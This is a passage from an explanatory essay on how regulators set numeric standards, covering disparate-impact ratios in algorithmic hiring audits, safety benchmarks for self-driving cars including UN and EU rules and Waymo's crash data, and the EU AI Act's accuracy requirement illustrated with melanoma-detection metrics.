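These are good arguments for investigating a low ratio, but not for ending an audit because the ratio is high. Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates in audits and add three checks that a developer can make before using a model: how well it predicts, whether it predicts equally well for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing for each group. For example, a model might select 40% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 1. If 80% of the selected men but only 50% of the selected women turn out to be good at the job, the model is much worse at recognising capable women, which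 the ratio does not measure.

They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from a later lawsuit, since that protection would give companies more reason to choose favourable data. I think this matters more than the choice of statistic, because a developer can optimise for any measure that guarantees legal protection.

### New York City's audit law

New York City requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and combinations of the two, by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest one. The employer must post a summary of the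 audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.50, although the employer could still face a discrimination case.

Many tools score candidates without selecting any. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This is easy to standardise but may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 52% of men and 48% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 14% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

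Without a pass mark, no result is illegal in itself, so companies have one less reason to manipulate the figure. The 80% line probably still has influence, because a journalist or lawyer who sees 0.78 on a company's website will know that federal investigators used to treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The larger problem so far has been that few employers publish anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

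In December 2025, auditors from the state comptroller's office reported finding at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed. The city had found one. An employer may also calculate that a fine, which starts at no more than $500, costs less than publishing a ratio that could help someone sue.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close any such cases it was still investigating. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money.

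On hiring, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June, calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It does not discuss the 80% figure, but it mainly argues that such comparisons lead employers to adjust their decisions according to race. According to the opinion, almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and validation is so burdensome that employers protect themselves this way instead. It counts 34 "essential" requirements for the documentation alone in one common type of validation study.

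In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a promotion exam that the city of New Haven gave its firefighters. On the test for captain, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The ratio was low enough to start such a case, but the Court held that throwing out the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost.

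Like the Office of Legal Counsel, Raghavan and Kim expect employers to aim for equal numbers to avoid a costly inquiry, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They want more thorough checks of whether a model is fair, while the Office wants to make disparate impact cases much harder to win. The Office would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, accept any rational business reason for them, and treat disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. The warehouse company could then defend its rule about gaps with a plausible remark about reliability, whether its ratio was 0.70 or 0.30.

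The complaint about the cost of validation is fair, and a cheaper way to justify a reasonable test would reduce the pressure to manipulate the ratio. But the opinion's proposed reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the court ruled against an employer despite findings that it had not meant to discriminate. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and workers can still sue because Congress has not repealed the 1991 provision. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, who could still lose in court if they relied on it.

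Agencies have since begun to remove the guidelines. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office, OPM, deleted references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, which would not change how other agencies interpret and apply them. The National Law Review reported target dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. In October the EEOC sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The same month, it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

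The EEOC may also stop collecting the data people need for such comparisons. Large employers file annual reports on the race and sex of their workers, and the commission has voted two to one to advance a proposal to end the reports. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, defended the data as useful for disparate impact analysis, employers' checks on themselves and new state laws. New York City's rules define the impact ratio separately, so employers there will still have to publish it if the federal guidelines disappear.

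## How safe a self-driving car must be

Hiring law has had a numeric threshold of 80% since 1978, but regulators deciding whether a car could drive itself began with only a phrase. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), British law judges human drivers against a "careful and competent" driver, who resembles the reasonably prudent person of American negligence law. An engineer building a car to meet this standard has to know how soon such a driver notices a van drifting into her lane, how hard she brakes and how often she kills someone.

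Regulators have tried to fill in the phrase with a simulated driver, a death rate, a documented argument and a list of driving behaviours.

### A simulated driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car for long stretches at up to 130 km/h while a human stays ready to take over. They work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The systems must be free of "unreasonable risks", meaning that overall risk may not exceed that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. They must also not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

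The regulation's annex describes two computer models of a competent and careful driver, which are used to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. In the first, the driver can avoid a collision only by braking once the danger is clear. In the second, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "brake-only" and "anticipating" are easier to remember.

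| | Brake-only driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a car cutting in when | it is 0.375 m off the centre of its lane | it moves sideways and the gap could become unsafe |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | no separate step |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | up to 4 m/s² at first, and up to 6 m/s² if the gap is critical |

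The 0.375 metres is the distance that cars normally wander within a lane, so the brake-only driver ignores smaller movements.

These models are guidance, but the binding text has a formula for cut-ins. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in m/s², and 0.35 allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. This time is measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

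### One van cutting in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and closing at 10 metres per second on a van travelling at 64 km/h in the next lane. The van is 1.9 metres wide, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and starts to drift into the car's lane at a steady 1 metre per second. After 1.1 seconds, its tyre is 30 centimetres over the line, 12.5 metres ahead of the car.

The time to collision is then 1.25 seconds. The formula gives 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid the van. The two model drivers would do the following:

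1. The brake-only driver notices the van after 0.375 seconds, needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 before braking. By then 1.53 seconds have passed and the gap is down to about 8 metres. The car hits the van while still closing at about 15 km/h.
2. The anticipating driver recognises the risk as soon as the van starts to drift, because the gap is already short for the car's speed. Braking begins after 0.75 seconds, with 16 metres left. Even at 4 m/s², the car matches the van's speed with almost 2 metres to spare.

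So one competent and careful driver could easily prevent a collision that the other could not. The binding formula requires the car to do better than the brake-only driver here, which is consistent with the annex's statement that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

*Regulation 157* does not require the car to avoid the van if the gap is only 11 metres. The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. It uses the same kind of formula with an allowance of 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35, and would require a shuttle to avoid the van at any gap above 10.8 metres. If the shuttle's passengers are standing, the threshold rises to about 22 metres, because the formula then assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², presumably because harder braking would throw them to the floor. The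 EU thresholds apply in any weather, but no vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a manufacturer would have to keep its vehicles off icy roads.

These figures are precise enough for a test engineer, but their link to real careful drivers is weaker. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) applied the two models to 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. Both models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later than they had. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because in a near-crash, by definition, somebody avoided the collision. Still, it is doubtful that a model represents a careful driver if it reacts later than ordinary drivers did in the same situations.

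The models also cover only three events: a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a vehicle ahead braking suddenly. That may be enough for one lane of a motorway, but a city taxi also meets cyclists, roadworks and police officers directing traffic, and nobody has specified a reaction time for each of those.

### One death in ten million hours

The EU rules require manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, using accident data, data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. According to a footnote, "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" when a vehicle enters the market. This rate covers every kind of event at once and is based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

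This performance tolerance has little legal effect, because the footnote lets a manufacturer use other measures if it shows that they leave no unreasonable risk. Unlike the UN, the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The definition does not require the human driver in that comparison to be careful.

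Counting deaths per hour also favours slow vehicles. A limit of one death per ten million hours allows two deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. It allows 6.7 for a shuttle averaging 15 km/h, but only 1.25 for a truck averaging 80 km/h. Since passengers want to cover a distance, deaths per kilometre would often be the fairer comparison.

In its comments on the draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, wanted the minimum level of safety to cover serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time. It also wanted authorities to set the acceptable level, but the final text left that choice largely to the manufacturer.

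The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March without changing the footnote. It also added a requirement, with no tolerance, for self-parking cars to avoid every collision with people, vehicles or objects that cross, cut in or stand in their path. This is possible only because such cars are slow. The amendment caps their speed at 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to set a limit that suits the car park. With the braking and delay that the EU formula assumes, a car that must stop within 2 metres when a child steps out can go no faster than about 13 km/h. If zero collisions were required on public roads, cars would have to pass every parked car at that speed.

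### Thirty million hours without a death

Showing that a vehicle meets the 10⁻⁷ figure is harder than choosing the figure. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To reject a rate of 10⁻⁷ or more with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs enough hours that a vehicle exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of no deaths:

e^(−T × 10⁻⁷) = 0.05, so T = 3.0 × 10⁷ hours.

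That is about 30 million hours, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. If anyone dies during the test, the manufacturer needs more.

| Deaths during the test | Hours needed | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 1.5 billion km |
| 1 | 47 million | 2.4 billion km |
| 2 | 63 million | 3.1 billion km |
| 3 | 78 million | 3.9 billion km |

A vehicle safer than the limit can still fail the test. One that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a death, and even one that is ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. If the manufacturer could extend the test to the next row of the table after each death, a vehicle exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of passing by the third row, instead of 5%. Somebody therefore has to set the number of attempts in advance, as with repeated IQ tests.

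EU law made such a test even slower. Until the 2026 amendment, which lifted the cap for self-parking cars, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. If each vehicle worked ten hours a day, a fleet that grew by 1,500 at the start of every year would need almost three years to reach 30 million hours. By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times. Adding up hours from different versions makes sense only if no update made the vehicle more dangerous, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

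The footnote therefore proposes a figure for market introduction that nobody can confirm by driving the cars beforehand, so manufacturers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can count minor crashes, which happen far more often, and assume that deaths will fall in proportion. They can also simulate millions of dangerous encounters, but the result then depends on whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. Someone still has to judge whether this evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

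### An argument in place of a pass mark

The newest UN rules centre on that judgement. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted UN Regulation 185 for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a separate treaty so that countries with different ways of certifying cars can use the same approach.

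Regulation 185 was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

The main document a manufacturer has to produce is a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car handles roadworks safely. It would argue that the car recognises cones, signs and workers and stops when unsure, and support each part of that argument with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. The approval authority then looks for gaps in the argument and evidence.

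The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, meaning how the company finds hazards, decides on changes and learns from incidents. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, keep monitoring the cars after sale and equip them to record safety data. In meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely on these tools more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

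The regulation still includes, as a "general concept", the requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers be asked, in official guidance, to explain how they determine and apply this concept. According to a summary of the revised text, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer may compare its car with a reference driver, such as a simulated one, with a set of behaviours, or with both, and no approach is presumed to be better than another.

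Two companies could therefore win approval with different ideas of a careful driver. This flexibility helps because a robot taxi and a motorway truck face different dangers, and a fixed list of tests would encourage manufacturers to design for those tests. But it also tempts companies to pick the reading that is easiest to satisfy, a problem Sheppard saw in automating any vague standard. An approval authority can resist this only if its staff understand the system about as well as the people who built it. Any outsider with a test track can check the result of a formula such as the one for cut-ins, whereas a safety case is hard to check without the manufacturer's evidence.

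Technology may make such arguments harder to write. Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to steering, so a manufacturer might no longer be able to argue separately that its car detects the cones and that it stops for them. According to document summaries from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan raised the concern at an October 2026 meeting that engineers can see little of how such a model makes decisions and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. At the same meeting, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that lacked matching provisions for assessing them.

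Numbers are also returning, as evidence within the safety case. The European Commission presented research on safety indicators at that meeting, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator was distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such indicators help with the problem of rare events because a fleet produces data on following distance every second. But Goodhart's law applies here too, because developers can lengthen following distances without making the car better at detecting cyclists.

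### Britain's ten principles

Britain also needs its own definition of "careful and competent", because Parliament wrote the phrase into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The act requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, contains the draft principles.

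Its ten principles describe how a vehicle should drive:

- It should follow traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards early, adapt to the road and the weather, and be predictable.
- It should improve safety for all road users, and interact safely with them and with the emergency services.
- It should operate only within the limits of its design, and its designers should take account of the territory where it will drive.

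None of the principles contains a number. The transport minister must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but they do not determine the decision.

The paper gives several reasons for defining careful and competent driving by behaviours. When an earlier call for evidence asked what such driving is, most respondents described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. Examiners already assess human drivers this way, and British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Behaviours can also be tested before a vehicle goes on sale, and officials can later use the same list to judge a vehicle's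 actions in a particular collision.

The Department considered and rejected a numeric target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small in the short to medium term to give statistically significant results. A fair benchmark would be hard to build, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures would also come too late, since the minister has to decide before the vehicles have driven enough to produce any. These are sound reasons for not making a number a condition of entry, but weaker reasons for having no number later, when the fleet has grown. The act also requires ministers to report every year on whether the vehicles are meeting its two aims.

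The Department for Transport assumes that if each vehicle shows careful and competent behaviours, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. A driving test works for humans because someone who can handle an unfamiliar junction for an examiner can usually handle others. Software can pass the same test and then fail at something no human would find difficult, such as a row of cones in an unusual pattern. The behaviours are therefore a proxy for safety, as reaction times are, and only data from the road can show how good a proxy.

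In the commissioned research, members of the public discussed the phrase in six workshops at three locations. They gave it moderate support as a benchmark and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was stricter than average driving, but they often found it ambiguous without further explanation. They described careful driving through behaviours and seldom through statistics or outcomes. One suggestion, the advanced driving exam, appealed to other participants. These findings support the Department's choice as a way of explaining the standard to people. The workshops did not investigate whether the behaviours predict crashes, so the findings are little evidence that they do.

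Some respondents to the call for evidence wanted vehicles to be safer than a careful and competent driver. A DG Cities survey report mentioned in the consultation found that promising this could significantly increase public support. The Department chose to require the same level of safety as a careful and competent driver because nobody had defined or measured the higher level, and because going beyond the UN's wording could delay vehicles that would make roads safer.

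### What Waymo's average measures

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in American cities, now has enough driving to compare with human crash rates. According to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

Waymo's cars drove about 435 million kilometres. At 50 km/h, that would take 8.7 million hours, less than a third of the time needed to show that they meet the EU figure, even if nobody had died. City taxis are slower, but even at 30 km/h the total would be only about half of what is needed. Injury crashes are more useful because they are more common. As a hypothetical example, if human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180, the 95% interval for the reduction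 would be about 79% to 85%, so chance could not plausibly explain it.

The remaining doubt is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. The benchmark has to match Waymo's streets, hours and weather, and allow for minor injuries that human drivers never report. Insurance claims provide some independent data. The Department for Transport cites research on claims over an earlier 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo supplied data for that study too, but the claims come from people seeking compensation, so the company has less influence over which events count.

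"Comparable human drivers" also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whom the law does not regard as careful and competent. In an invented example, such drivers cover 10% of the distance and cause 60% of the injury crashes. Everyone else causes the other 40% over 90% of the distance, so their crash rate is 44% of the average. An automated car that halves the average rate would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. A car with 82% fewer crashes would be safer than both, at 18% of the average rate. Waymo's margin is probably large enough to meet the British standard statistically, though the Department notes that American results from one company may not apply to Britain or to other companies.

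An average can hide worse results for one group, as it did with pulse oximeters. The earlier Waymo figures in the consultation are reassuring for two groups, with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. The sixth British principle, that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, would require checking the risk to each group.

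### Whether a good average is enough

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, but its city service continued, providing more than half a million rides a week.

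These incidents do not appear in the 82%, because a count of injury crashes leaves out a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone. The cars would still fall short of the British draft's list of behaviours, because they did not obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks or respond safely to instructions from the emergency services.

People who think a good average is not enough can cite how the law treats human drivers. A driver owes a duty of care to whoever is in danger at the time, and a court judges what the driver did on that occasion. A Montana jury convicted Rudy Stanko despite his accident-free record. Crashes that Waymo avoided in another city do not protect a road worker behind the cones. *Regulation 157* applies the same principle to motorway driving by requiring a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid, however good its record.

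Shared software is another reason to act before anyone is hurt. One person ignoring a road closure is little evidence that other drivers will, but every automated car with the same software may make the same mistake under the same conditions, as the several cars on the freeway showed. A harmless incident can therefore be a warning of many harmful ones, and a regulator who waits for the injury rate to rise will act too late.

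The opposite answer is that a self-driving car should not have to match a careful human in every situation, because banning it could put its passengers at greater risk. If California takes a driverless taxi off the freeway, many of its passengers will travel with a human driver instead. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes and automated cars would cause 18 over the same distance, including 6 that a careful human would have avoided. A rule that required cars to match a careful human in every situation would ban the automated cars because of those 6 crashes, resulting in 82 more crashes overall. Machines and people fail in different ways, so hardly any machine could pass such a rule, even one that would save many lives. Society also accepts human drivers as a group, although each is sometimes careless.

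Each answer is right for a different decision. Deciding whether to allow a kind of vehicle on the road means choosing between two totals of injured people, so the average should matter most, provided it is an average for the conditions in question. A figure for all of Waymo's miles does not show how its cars perform on freeways, let alone in freeway closures, so it can't prove that barring them from freeways will cause more injuries than it prevents. California's response fits this reasoning fairly well, because the state withdrew permission for freeways, where the fault had appeared, and let the city service continue.

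Whether a company must compensate someone its car has injured should depend on that particular crash, not on the average. The victims of the 6 avoidable crashes would have a claim against a careless human driver, and preventing the other 82 crashes does not make their injuries any less serious. A company that has prevented so many crashes can probably afford to compensate these victims, and having to pay gives it a reason to find out why the 6 crashes happened.

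## "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

Britain's draft principles for self-driving cars cover a single activity, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies one accuracy standard to software that marks exams, screens job applicants, assesses benefit claims and looks for cancer. Article 15 requires every high-risk AI system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for any of these systems.

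### Whom Article 15 binds, and when

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that only high-risk AI systems are directly required by law to be accurate. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and public services. The products are those that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, such as MRI scanners.

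The duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the EU market. Most providers may assess their own compliance if they keep detailed technical documentation, which must list and justify the metrics they used and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics. A hospital or employer that uses the system has to follow those instructions and monitor how it performs.

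None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, which include medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where a product's own safety law protects people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act, so medical device law may end up being the main law governing medical software.

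Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. One unit sold before the duties begin exempts later units of the same type and model. A company with a mediocre cancer detector therefore has a reason to launch it before August 2028 and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesigned version would find more cancers.

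### From the legislature to the provider

EU product laws usually state the result lawmakers want and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. In its request, the Commission explains that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs its task, not the statistical measure of the same name, and that any assessment must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

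Once the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat the system as meeting the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must demonstrate compliance another way.

No such standard exists for accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to be part of a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", but the committee has since rearranged the series. A July 2026 list from Luxembourg's standards body, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". (DIN, the German standards institute, still lists Part 2 under the old title, but the summary below it is about transparency.) Accuracy is now Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists that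 project as starting only on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft text for it.

Other standards are further along. The quality management standard has been published, the draft on risk management went to national standards bodies for comment in May, and the draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN.

Even a finished accuracy standard is unlikely to set a numeric threshold. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". The international standard for glucose meters could set a limit of 15% because it covered one kind of device with one use. No single figure would suit both a system that marks exams and one that detects cancer. The committee is also drafting a standard on how to evaluate computer vision, but that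 technique has many uses, and the same software might look for tumours or for scratches on a car door.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore expect the accuracy standard to set out how providers should choose, measure and document their metrics, but to leave the hard decisions to providers. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the researchers were unsure whether anyone was developing them.

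The Act does require the provider to set a number. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider has to set its goals before it sees the results, as IDx did with its eye-disease software, but it still decides how demanding those goals are.

### Which metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the provider's decision into four choices: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and where to set the acceptance threshold. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. One such app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8%.

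In statistics, accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma. Software that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 99,800, so it is 99.8% accurate but misses all 200 cases. The table compares it with two invented tests, named after their sensitivity and specificity.

| | Always "no" | 90/90 test | 70/99 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 200 | 0 | 180 | 140 |
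| False alarms, of 99,800 | 0 | 9,980 | 998 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | none raised | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 50% | 90% | 84.5% |
| F1 score (combines precision and sensitivity) | 0% | 3.5% | 20.9% |

The useless software scores better on accuracy. This measure gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, although the first can kill and the second usually means an unnecessary appointment and some anxious days.

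A news headline reported that the real app was 99.8% accurate "in ruling out cancer", which presumably means that 99.8% of its all-clears are correct. Almost any test for a rare disease looks good on this measure. In the example, always answering "no" also scores 99.8%, and the 90/90 test scores 99.98%. The app's figure would be more impressive if melanoma were much more common among its patients than among the people in the example.

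A provider could instead decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma, and weight errors accordingly. The 90/90 test finds 180 more melanomas than software that always returns "no", but it also produces 9,980 false alarms. It is worth using only if a missed melanoma is at least 55 times as bad as a false alarm, which many people would readily accept. Preferring it to the 70/99 test is harder to justify, because it finds 40 more melanomas but produces 8,982 more false alarms, or about 225 for each additional melanoma.

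Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such ratio assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject. But a provider who refuses to choose a ratio still has to choose a test, which will favour some ratios over others.

### Several metrics at once

Common ways of combining metrics can rank the same tests differently. In the table, the 90/90 test has the higher balanced accuracy, but the 70/99 test has a much higher F1 score. A provider could truthfully report whichever score suited its product.

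Each of these scores contains a hidden judgement about harm. Balanced accuracy gives the 200 people with melanoma the same total weight as the 99,800 without it, so one missed melanoma counts as much as 499 false alarms. This ratio depends only on how rare the disease is. If melanoma were ten times as common, a missed case would count as much as only 49 false alarms, though it would be just as dangerous to the patient.

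The F1 score belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable setting, β, which is meant to express how much more important sensitivity is than precision. In F1, β is 1, so the two are equally important. For the 90/90 test to score higher than the 70/99 test, a provider would have to raise β above 12. A provider could not tell from the 12 that it means accepting 225 extra false alarms for each additional melanoma caught. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue more generally that even a provider who knows its priorities will struggle to express them through β, and that an auditor will struggle to infer those priorities from the score.

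They suggest that reporting metrics separately would make the provider's priorities easier to see. It would also help the buyer. A hospital that knows a test's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how many cancers and false alarms to expect among its own patients, as long as those patients resemble the people in the provider's test. It cannot do this if the instructions give only an accuracy of 98.9%. Article 15 requires the provider to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics", but does not list which metrics are relevant.

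Even if the metrics are reported separately, somebody still has to balance them when setting a minimum for each. Requiring 90% sensitivity excludes the 70/99 test, and requiring 95% specificity excludes the other.

### Which patients

A provider measures its metrics on a test set, a collection of cases that the software did not learn from. Researchers often include a much higher share of melanomas than a doctor would see, because they need enough of them to draw conclusions. In a test set of 500 melanomas and 500 harmless moles, the 90/90 test would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%. Among the 100,000 people in the example, the same test has a precision of 1.8%. A declared precision therefore means little unless the provider also says how common melanoma was in the test set.

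As with pulse oximeters, a good overall score can hide worse results for people with dark skin. Suppose that 10 of the 200 people with melanoma have dark skin, and that the software finds 175 of the other 190 melanomas but only 5 of these 10. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but its sensitivity for people with dark skin is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%. The provider therefore knows only that the software probably does worse for them.

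The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which keeps each group's share the same in the test set as in the full data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A provider can match the share of women and the share of people with dark skin and still have hardly any dark-skinned women. Matching every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis takes a very large collection of images. A provider with fewer images has to decide which characteristics matter most, and that choice determines the groups for which it can detect errors.

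Less obvious features can matter too, such as which camera took the picture. If one patient has several photographs, some may end up in the training data and others in the test set. The software may then score well on the test partly because it has already learned from that patient's skin. Putting all of a patient's photographs in the same set avoids this and gives a better estimate of how the software will do with new patients, but it makes the other characteristics harder to balance.

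Many developers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many random test sets from the same data and records how much the score varies. This can show that 200 melanomas are too few for a precise result, but it cannot measure how the software performs on people who are not in the data.

### Good enough for what

The acceptance threshold depends on what the software replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a dermatologist only if a family doctor finds a suspicious mole. Suppose 20 of 1,000 high-risk patients have melanoma and dermatologists find 19. The 90/90 test would find 18 on average, so replacing the dermatologists with it would mean missing one more cancer.

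The same test could save lives if used alongside family doctors. If the doctors find 120 of the 200 melanomas in the general population, and the software catches 90% of the 80 they miss, 72 more people get treatment. But nearly 10,000 healthy people would also need an appointment. In a region with few dermatologists, those appointments might delay treatment for people who do have cancer, and the 70/99 test could be the better choice even though it finds fewer melanomas.

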